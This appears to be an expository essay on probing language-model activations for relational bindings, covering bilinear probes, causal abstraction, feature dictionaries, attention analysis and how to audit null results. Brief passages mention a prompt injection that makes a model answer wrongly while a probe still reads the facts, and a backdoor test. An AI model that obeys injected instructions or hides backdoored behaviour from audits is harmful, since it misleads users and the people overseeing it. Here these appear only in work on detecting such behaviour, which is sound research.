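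They also assume that a model never produces the same activation for two different inputs, which is plausible because activations are long lists of real numbers. One could then in principle recover S from R, so the two sides are equal. This means the activations contain exactly as much information about who lives where as the text does, and a perfect probe would reveal something about the text but nothing about how the model represents it.

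The same reasoning applies to a probe that reads a single position. The activation at "France" after "Alice lives in" would differ at least slightly from the one after "Bob lives in", and an unlimited probe could use that difference to identify Alice. The earlier proof that every probe at "France" must fail assumed that the activation contained only the country and an order label, but a real activation probably contains faint traces of much more. If so, an unlimited probe's success would be weak evidence of how the model stores the fact, whether the probe read one position or two.

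Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available. They rejected selectivity as a guide because it penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. They also used deep probes to name the grammatical relation between two words from both words' vectors. In 11 languages, BERT's vectors supplied at most 12 percent more information than word vectors that ignore context. They granted that a model may make information easier to extract, but left it to others to define "ease of extraction".

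*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that counts the bits needed to describe the correct answers given the activations. A probe that is hard to learn scores worse, even if it ends up accurate. A probe that only compares two labels would score well, since the comparison takes one multiplication. With this measure, the objection becomes a question of how much of the computation the probe has to do, rather than a yes-or-no question.

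### When swaps prove too little

Swaps seem to avoid the problem because they test what the model uses. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a swap can also get its result from a tool that the experimenters trained. They study causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. To find the right part of an activation h to swap, experimenters can train a reversible map φ that turns h into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value from another input and then map the result back:

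new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one coordinate replaced).

If φ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm passes the test. Since the activation determines the input, φ can compute any variable in the algorithm, such as Alice's country, and store it in its own coordinate. After the replacement, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The experimenters then attribute to the network a computation that φ and its inverse perform.

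The proof assumes that:

- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, as is the case for texts
- every layer keeps all the information about the input
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

It shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training on limited data would find it.

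In practice, training often found a φ that worked. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one of two friends gives something to the other. The algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the swaps had the predicted effect 100 percent of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

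Linear maps came close to that only in fully trained models, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they weren't a complete safeguard.

Feng and Steinhardt's swaps are much less exposed to this problem because the swaps replaced whole activations or added an average difference between labels, without training a map to produce the desired answers. Feng and colleagues also used a fixed linear subspace. They trained another subspace by gradient descent, but it failed on the third person.

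### How well do the replies work?

Restricting the matrix W to a low rank limits how much a probe can memorize. When Hewitt and Liang cut a linear tagging probe to rank 10, its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0 and it lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. Feng and colleagues' score uses just 50 of 5,120 directions, but that is still enough to memorize every pairing. Their passages drew on 60 names and 16 countries, and a table of names by countries has 16 columns, so its rank is at most 16. Fifty directions could therefore hold a fixed answer for every name and country, provided the activations keep the words distinct. The protection comes from the random pairings, which make such a table useless. Low rank also can't stop a probe from comparing two labels, which takes only a rank-one matrix.

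Held-out names and wording are a more demanding test. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on names it hadn't seen in training, but Feng and colleagues' score carried over from simple sentences about countries to rewritten stories and to other attributes. Still, a probe that compares labels would pass this test too, because the rule "same label" doesn't depend on the names or the wording.

New wording does help show what the probe contributes. In "The former lives in France. The latter lives in Thailand.", "the latter" refers to Bob. Multiplying two activations by a fixed matrix can't establish this unless the model has already put the result in the labels, so the model has interpreted the sentence, though the probe may carry out the last step.

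The strongest reply comes from the label switches, which reversed the model's answers when made on one side but not when made on both. A model that only added up the separate effects of the two labels couldn't produce this pattern, for the same reason that an additive probe can't detect a match. Some later step in the model must therefore combine the labels, so the imaginary network that never compares them does not describe the models Feng and Steinhardt tested well.

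The Hessian score measures this interaction directly, but it doesn't exactly match the model's own comparison because it uses the directions for people at both positions. The label switches also show only what happens when a question is present, whereas the probe recovers all six facts from a passage without one. The model may not have compared the labels for any of those facts by then.

### Can attention make the same comparison?

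An attention score has the same bilinear form as the probe, with W_QᵀW_K in place of W. In Tulu-2-13b, each head's queries and keys have 128 components, so W_QᵀW_K can have a rank of up to 128, more than the 50 directions in Feng and colleagues' score. A single head could therefore, in principle, compute the same score as the probe.

This doesn't prove that any attention head compares the labels, and the vision experiments found only a weak correlation between the bilinear probe's scores and attention. A head's matrices may pick out other directions, such as those for grammar or nearby words, just as CLIP's dot product missed pairings that another matrix recovered. Attention could also copy both labels to one position without comparing them and leave the multiplication to an MLP. Even if a head compares labels, it may not compare the two activations that the probe uses. In Prakash and colleagues'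 account, the model copies the label to the end of the question and matches it there, so the relevant head would compare "France" with a later position rather than with the first "Alice".

### Is a fact represented if only a comparison reveals it?

Suppose a model has read the passage and labelled Alice and France but hasn't yet compared the labels. Whether it already represents that Alice lives in France depends partly on what "represent" means.

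Philosophers have long disagreed about when a system represents something explicitly. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) describes the classical view of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, which requires a distinct physical unit whose own syntactic structure encodes the content, much as a written sentence's does. Under the labelling scheme, no single activation encodes "Alice lives in France" in this way.

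The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed a different test in "When is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990). According to Steiner, Kirsh thought explicitness had more to do with how quickly a system can retrieve and use information than with how the information is laid out. One of his conditions is that a system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning the number of steps doesn't grow with the amount of material. A printed phone book meets a standard like this fairly well when you look up a number by name, but to find a name by number you may have to read the whole book, even though it contains the answer.

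Kirsh was asking when information is explicit, which is a narrower question than when a system represents it at all. But if representation requires a directly usable form, whether the model represents that Alice lives in France depends on what reads the activations. A process with access only to "France" would need information from elsewhere to identify who lives there. An attention head compares one query with the keys at all earlier positions in parallel, so a longer list requires more computation but no more sequential steps. If some head compares the labels, the fact is available almost immediately and is close to explicit, unless the labels are too imprecise to compare, as they seem to be in the middle of long lists.

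Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives more importance to whether the model uses the information. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she proposes three criteria and shows how to test them with probes and other methods. Roughly, the activations must carry information about a property, the information must play a causal role in a particular task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so use is necessary but not sufficient.

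The activations at "Alice" and "France", as a pair, plausibly meet all three criteria for the task of saying where Alice lives. Their labels together determine the answer, and switching one label changes it. After the switch, the model answers "Bangkok" although the passage still says France, so the activations can misrepresent the passage. In the ideal case, neither activation meets the first criterion by itself. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, likewise explains representation by internal states whose relations to the world a system can use to perform a task. Here, matching labels correspond to a person and the country they live in.

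*Representation in large language models* argues against tying representation to a task, because this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The restriction has some value for binding, because Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model used the same stored trait in some tasks but apparently not in others.

Any view based on use has a bigger problem, which is that it may count too many things as representations. The words of the passage also carry information about where Alice lives, and changing "France" to "Italy" changes the answer to "Rome". The words can also mislead, if the passage is false about the real Alice. By this standard, the model might represent the fact as soon as it receives the text. By Kirsh's test, the labels add something because the model has already worked out who goes with which country, so a single comparison gives the answer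 however the passage was worded.

Some philosophers combine the two approaches. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. By that standard, "Alice lives in France" would be most explicit if the model stored the pairing where a linear probe could read it, and less explicit if finding it required comparing positions. Steiner also allows the structure that carries a content to have separate parts, which could include activations at two positions.

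He criticizes views like Kirsh's for blurring the difference between information a system can access and information it is accessing now. After reading the passage, the model may be able to access Alice's country without yet doing so. Once it starts to answer a question about her, it has to access that information. A pairwise probe on the activations at "Alice" and "France" gives the same score in both cases, because causal masking keeps a later question from changing those activations.

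## What does a failed probe show about whether a relation is represented?

A null result is a probe's failure to read a property better than chance or a simple baseline. When the property is a relation, such as who lives where, researchers could take a null result to support any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. A linear probe can't read the relation at this position and layer.
2. A probe can't read it at any single position.
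3. A bilinear probe can't read it from any pair of positions.
4. The model doesn't use it.
5. The model doesn't represent it at all.

Each claim in the list needs evidence that the claims above it don't need. But the claims don't form a strict logical chain, because a model can store a relation without using it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the general problem. Let φ(s) be the model's representation of an input s, and p the probe. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, the two representations must differ, but they may also differ when the probe's outputs are the same. In the ideal case described earlier, every probe at "France" fails for this reason. The paper concludes that a probe can show that something is absent from a representation only if it loses none of the information in that representation.

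### From one failed probe to absence

To claim that a linear probe can't read the relation at one position and layer, researchers need enough data and a fair baseline. Suppose a weak signal in an activation would let a probe answer 55 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. With 100 test passages, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result would look like chance. Researchers would need about 600 passages for an 80 percent chance of detecting the signal with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies probes for bias in six models, similarly treats a bias audit as a problem of statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. In that study, more flexible probes didn't succeed where linear probes had failed.

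A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes that predicted which ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe scored 6.4 points higher than a baseline that used only how often the model omitted each ingredient. The signal was concentrated in layers 16 to 24, and the two probes at layer 8 found nothing specific to the dish.

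To show that the relation can't be read from any single position, researchers would also need to test the other positions and layers, and to include probes that multiply components of one activation. In Feng and Steinhardt's multiple-choice task, the model stored an option's letter at the end of the option's line, and in *Legible Failures* the answer was usually readable at the end of the question. Taken literally, the claim that no probe could succeed at any position is probably false, since activations are likely to contain faint traces of much of the text. The claim is useful if it specifies the type of probe and the amount of training data.

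A relation can be unreadable at every single position and still be present as a match between two. Reading more positions can make a large difference, as the gap between 0.8 and 94.1 percent in Huang and colleagues' vision experiment suggests. A search over pairs can include the simpler probes. If we add a constant 1 to the end of each activation, the bilinear score becomes

xᵀWy + a·x + b·y + c,

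which contains a linear probe on each position. Pairing a position with itself gives a one-vector quadratic probe.

If this search also fails, it rules out only relations that a single comparison can reveal. In the gender-bias passages of Feng and colleagues, the text links "CEO" to Canada and Canada to "female". A model could store these as two separate matches, with no shared label on "CEO" and "female". A probe would then have to find both matches and combine them. A bilinear probe can also fail because its matrix compares the wrong directions, as CLIP's dot product does, or because its score fails to distinguish labels that the model represents differently, as happened with three people.

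Showing that a model doesn't use a relation requires interventions, but these can also miss a relation that the model does use. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" when the word "Aunt" appears again. To stop the model from answering "Sally", they had to alter the scores of roughly 3 to 10 percent of its attention heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head compensates. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. An edit may therefore leave the answer unchanged only because the model has another way to reach it.

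A model's wrong answers don't prove that the relation is absent either. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one condition, the probe identified the right candidate 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. Feng and colleagues' probe still found the facts when an injected instruction led the model to answer wrongly.

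### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents which of two accounts belongs to a firm called Harlow. A typical passage is "Harlow owns account K. Denby owns account T." The auditor trains a linear probe at the account letter to predict whether Harlow owns that account. On 1,000 test passages, the probe is right 51 percent of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

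#### Word order

If the passages said "Account K belongs to Harlow", causal masking would make the probe fail at the first account, because the firm's name comes later. In the passages used here, the firm comes first, so the model could have copied its name to the account's position.

The auditor should toss one coin to decide which firm comes first and another to decide which account does. It also helps to repeat the test with Harlow always first. The account's place in the list then gives the answer, so a probe that reads only an order label should be nearly perfect. There are two likely outcomes:

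- **The probe succeeds with the fixed order but fails with the random one.** It can read the account's place in the list but not its owner, as the labelling scheme predicts. This isn't yet evidence of binding, because a model can record the order of accounts without linking them to firms.
- **The probe fails both times.** It can't even read the account's place in the list. Dai and colleagues found that linear methods can usually read such an index from an attribute's activation, so the auditor should suspect the choice of layer or a lack of training data.

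#### A question to the model

Next, the auditor asks the model which account Harlow owns. If the model answers correctly for nearly all the randomised passages, it has information about the pairing by the time it answers, so the relation can't be wholly absent. But the model may not have compared the labels before the question arrived.

If the model does no better than chance, it may have stored the pairing but failed to use it. The auditor needs the remaining tests to find out whether it did.

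A model's answers can also be more informative than a probe. In the recipe study, the model correctly predicted its own behaviour 87.8 percent of the time, better than the best probe. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* concludes that behaviour, self-report and probing measure different things and that none can replace the others.

#### A positive control

The auditor then trains the same kind of probe on a relation that the model has been shown to bind, such as people and countries in sentences of the same form. The evidence for binding is that the model answers correctly and that switching labels reverses its answers. If the linear probe fails on countries too, it can't detect this kind of binding, and its failure on accounts is no evidence about whether the model represents them. If it finds the countries but not the accounts, the failure is stronger evidence that the model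 doesn't represent the accounts.

*Before the Choice* shows why a control is necessary. The researchers preregistered a test for information about a state the model had not chosen, with 293 pairs of cases in the main comparison. The model had passed a behavioural test, but the probe stayed near chance and did much worse than a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. Either the information wasn't accessible in the activations, or the probe couldn't read it. A bilinear probe in the same work failed even on states that the prompt gave explicitly, so a null result from that probe couldn't show which explanation was right.

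#### A bilinear probe

For a bilinear probe, the auditor has to choose pairs of positions. The token after a name can carry part of the label, so reasonable candidates are the firm's name or the next token on one side, and the account letter or the full stop on the other. Testing all four pairs at every layer of a 40-layer model takes 160 probes.

If each probe had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, about eight would pass even without any signal. The auditor should therefore choose the best probe on one set of passages and report its accuracy on another set that has new firms and accounts.

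If this probe succeeds, the two activations together contain the pairing, although the probe may be making a comparison that the model hasn't made. If it fails, the failure is evidence against matching labels at these positions, provided that a control, a bilinear probe trained in the same way and with the same number of pairs, recovered the countries. Feng and colleagues derived their score from the model's behaviour partly because a matrix fitted to labelled examples can capture only the variation in those examples. A probe trained on passages with two firms may therefore fail on passages with ten, even if the model distinguishes all ten.

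#### A label switch

If the model answers correctly, the auditor can switch the labels on the two accounts, as Feng and Steinhardt did with countries. If the model then outputs that Harlow owns T, and switching the firms' labels as well changes the answer back to K, the model uses matching labels to answer.

If the switch has no effect on accounts but works on countries, the model probably finds the account in another way, such as through a copied firm name. If the model couldn't answer the question before the switch, there is no correct answer to reverse.

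The table gives the main combinations of results.

| Model's answers | Bilinear probe on countries | Bilinear probe on accounts | Label switch on accounts | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Succeeds | Succeeds | Reverses the answers | The model links firms to accounts through matching labels and uses them |
| Right | Succeeds | Fails | No effect | The model has the information, but in another form or at other positions |
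| Right | Fails | Fails | No effect | The model has the information, and the probes' failure is uninformative |
| Wrong | Succeeds | Succeeds | Not testable | The activations contain the pairing, but the model doesn't use it properly for this question |
| Wrong | Succeeds | Fails | Not testable | The pairing is probably absent, at least in the form the model uses for countries |

The linear probe's original failure is compatible with every row.

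### The cost of testing pairs

A text with n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different positions, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

| Tokens in the text | Single positions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | About 5 billion |

A bilinear probe also has many more weights than a linear one. In a model like Tulu-2-13b, each activation has 5,120 components, so a linear probe has about 5,000 weights and a full bilinear matrix has 5,120², or about 26 million. With only a few thousand training passages, a matrix that large can easily memorize them and then fail on new ones, which would look like a null result.

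Limiting the matrix to rank 50 reduces the problem. We can then write W = ABᵀ, where A and B each have 5,120 rows and 50 columns, for a total of

2 × 5,120 × 50 = 512,000 weights.

Feng and colleagues' score needs about half of that because it uses the same 50 directions at both positions.

A low rank also makes scoring faster, because we can reduce each activation to 50 numbers once and then compare only those. Scoring every ordered pair in a text of 1,000 tokens this way takes about 0.6 billion multiplications, compared with about 31 billion for the full matrix. An attention head also scores pairs of positions this way, so a single probe requires a manageable amount of computation.

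False alarms are harder to manage. If a probe wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it will flag about 5,000 in a text of 1,000 tokens. The auditor may also have to probe the two positions at different layers, since Feng and colleagues suggest that their model looks up the labels of people and countries at different layers. A model with 40 layers has 1,600 layer combinations for each pair of positions.

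Propositional probes avoid most of these comparisons by finding the relevant words first. A passage with two names and six attributes, each detected once, needs only 12 scores. This works only if the auditor knows in advance which kinds of words to look for.

### Why feature dictionaries have the same limit

Feature dictionaries are a way of searching activations without choosing the properties in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

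h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given activation. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

The coefficients at "France" depend only on the activation there, so they can't contain more information about who lives in France than that activation does. An ideal dictionary might have one feature for France and another for "first country mentioned", but it couldn't have one that was active only when Alice lives in France. The missing information is in the features at "Alice", so finding out whether Alice lives in France still requires comparing the two sets of features.

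Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the term "dark matter" for information that standard methods systematically miss. They give Feng and Steinhardt's labels as a likely example because these refer to another part of the text instead of describing a property of it. Feng and Steinhardt had found only that labels need to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. The labels could therefore be effectively random in each text, in which case neither a dictionary nor a linear probe would find a useful pattern. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural.

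Later results make the worst version of this problem less likely. Dai and colleagues found that the labels form a regular grid, so a dictionary might well learn a feature for "second person", although that feature still wouldn't identify who the second person is.

Dictionaries can also make a copied name hard to recognise. Suppose attention copies Alice's name to "France" after transforming it with a matrix A. If v is the usual direction for Alice, the copy lies along Av. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a dictionary would probably list v and Av as separate features, which they call echo features. An auditor who looked only for v at "France" would miss the stored name.

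They suggest training dictionaries on the differences between activations at two positions. In the ideal case, if people and countries use the same label direction u, the difference between "Alice" and "France" is

f(Alice) − g(France) + (s − t)u.

The last term is zero when the labels match and 2u or −2u when they don't. A dictionary could learn features for the two kinds of mismatch, and their absence would indicate a match. The search would still have to cover many pairs of positions.

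More recent dictionaries are mostly still limited to one position at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a "temporal" type that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features but still learns to rebuild one token's activation at a time. The paper proposes dictionaries for longer chunks of text. A chunk can contain both "Alice" and "France", but if a method only averages the chunk's activations, the algebra of additive probes still applies.

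The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that a dictionary may split one concept across several features, or that a specialised feature may take over part of the role of a general one. An inactive feature therefore doesn't mean that the information is absent.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, at Anthropic, combine dictionary features from two positions. They begin with the attention score. If x is a sum of features fᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and y is a sum of features gⱼ with coefficients bⱼ, the score expands into

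xᵀW_QK y = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀW_QK gⱼ) + (terms for biases and errors),

where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. If a head matched Alice's label to the label on "France", and the dictionaries had features for both labels, their product would appear as one of the large terms.

In a similar example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responded when the colour and the fruit fitted together, and another group responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then check it against the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The colour of bananas is a fact from training, so this isn't binding in the sense used here, but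 it shows that the method can find comparisons between two positions.

Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as a topic for future work. Their method explains an attention head's score for one pair of positions, but not directly why the head attended more to one position than to others. Also, if the dictionary doesn't capture the labels, the labels' contribution to the score ends up in the error terms. In one of their examples, error terms hid where an important feature came from.

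*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also describes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features, then turns the pairs into readable rules. It too starts from already extracted features.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies the idea to binding without a dictionary. The researchers gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B lists of nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular object. For each head that often attended to the right box, they compared the query q at the end of the question with the key k at each box's letter:

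ΔC = average of qkᵀ for the box with the matching order − average of qkᵀ for the other boxes.

The difference isolates the interactions that depend on matching order. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions involved. They did the same for the object's identity by changing which object the question and its box referred to.

The order component usually had two or three directions, and the identity component nine or ten. When the researchers exchanged one component between the keys of two boxes, some of the attention moved to the other box, and most of it moved when they exchanged both. Exchanging random directions had almost no effect. This agrees with the finding in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models use both order and identity, and it shows that individual heads compare both kinds of information. A probe that looked only for matching order labels would miss part of what these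 heads use.

This test is closer to the model's computation than a trained bilinear probe, because it starts from the queries and keys the model uses. But the researchers have to specify which features to look for, and in their examples the two components left part of the attention score unexplained. In experiments with small trained heads, the method also failed to separate two features properly when the head had too few dimensions for both. If the test found nothing for accounts and firms, the auditor would still need to rule out other features and other heads.

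### When a null result is good evidence of absence

None of this means that null results are worthless. Their value depends on how likely the probe would have been to succeed if the relation were present:

odds after the null result = odds before × (chance of a null result if present) / (chance of a null result if absent).

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model represents the pairing of accounts and firms. A bilinear probe has detected 90 percent of comparable relations, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the probe fails to find the pairing, the odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.95, which lowers the probability that the pairing is present to about 10 percent. If the model also fails a behavioural test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability drops to about 1 percent.

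If the model stores the pairing only as a match between labels, a probe at one position is no more likely to succeed when the pairing is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a null result is no evidence about whether the model represents the pairing.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) comes close to the favourable case, though it tests knowledge learned in training. The researchers converted a model to a more compact form, called Cloe, whose weights take only three values. Cloe did badly on some benchmarks. To find out whether it still had the knowledge it seemed to lack, they trained a linear probe on its final layer to answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The probe was right 26.19 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The same kind of probe reached 43.76 percent on the original model,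 close to that model's own score of 44.72 percent. The researchers concluded that much of the specialist knowledge was absent from Cloe's representation.

The comparison with the original model is the strongest part of this argument. The probe found the information in that closely related network, so its failure on Cloe is much better evidence than a null result alone. The researchers also tested the probe on artificial data, where it was perfect when the answer was linearly encoded and near chance when the answer was absent. That shows only that the probe worked as intended, since Cloe might store the knowledge differently. They report results only for the final layer, so Cloe could have the information at an earlier layer.

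*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* provides a similar comparison for relations. The probe found bilinear structure in models without the reversal curse, but nothing like it in similar models with the curse. Since the probe failed on the same models that failed to infer the reversed facts, this is reasonable evidence that those models lacked the bilinear structure, though they had still learned the facts in one direction.

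The argument that a model doesn't represent a relation is weaker if training may have changed the model's answers without removing the facts behind them, as in Feng and colleagues' backdoor test. Wrong answers then add little evidence for this conclusion, which depends almost entirely on how well the probe has detected comparable relations in that model.
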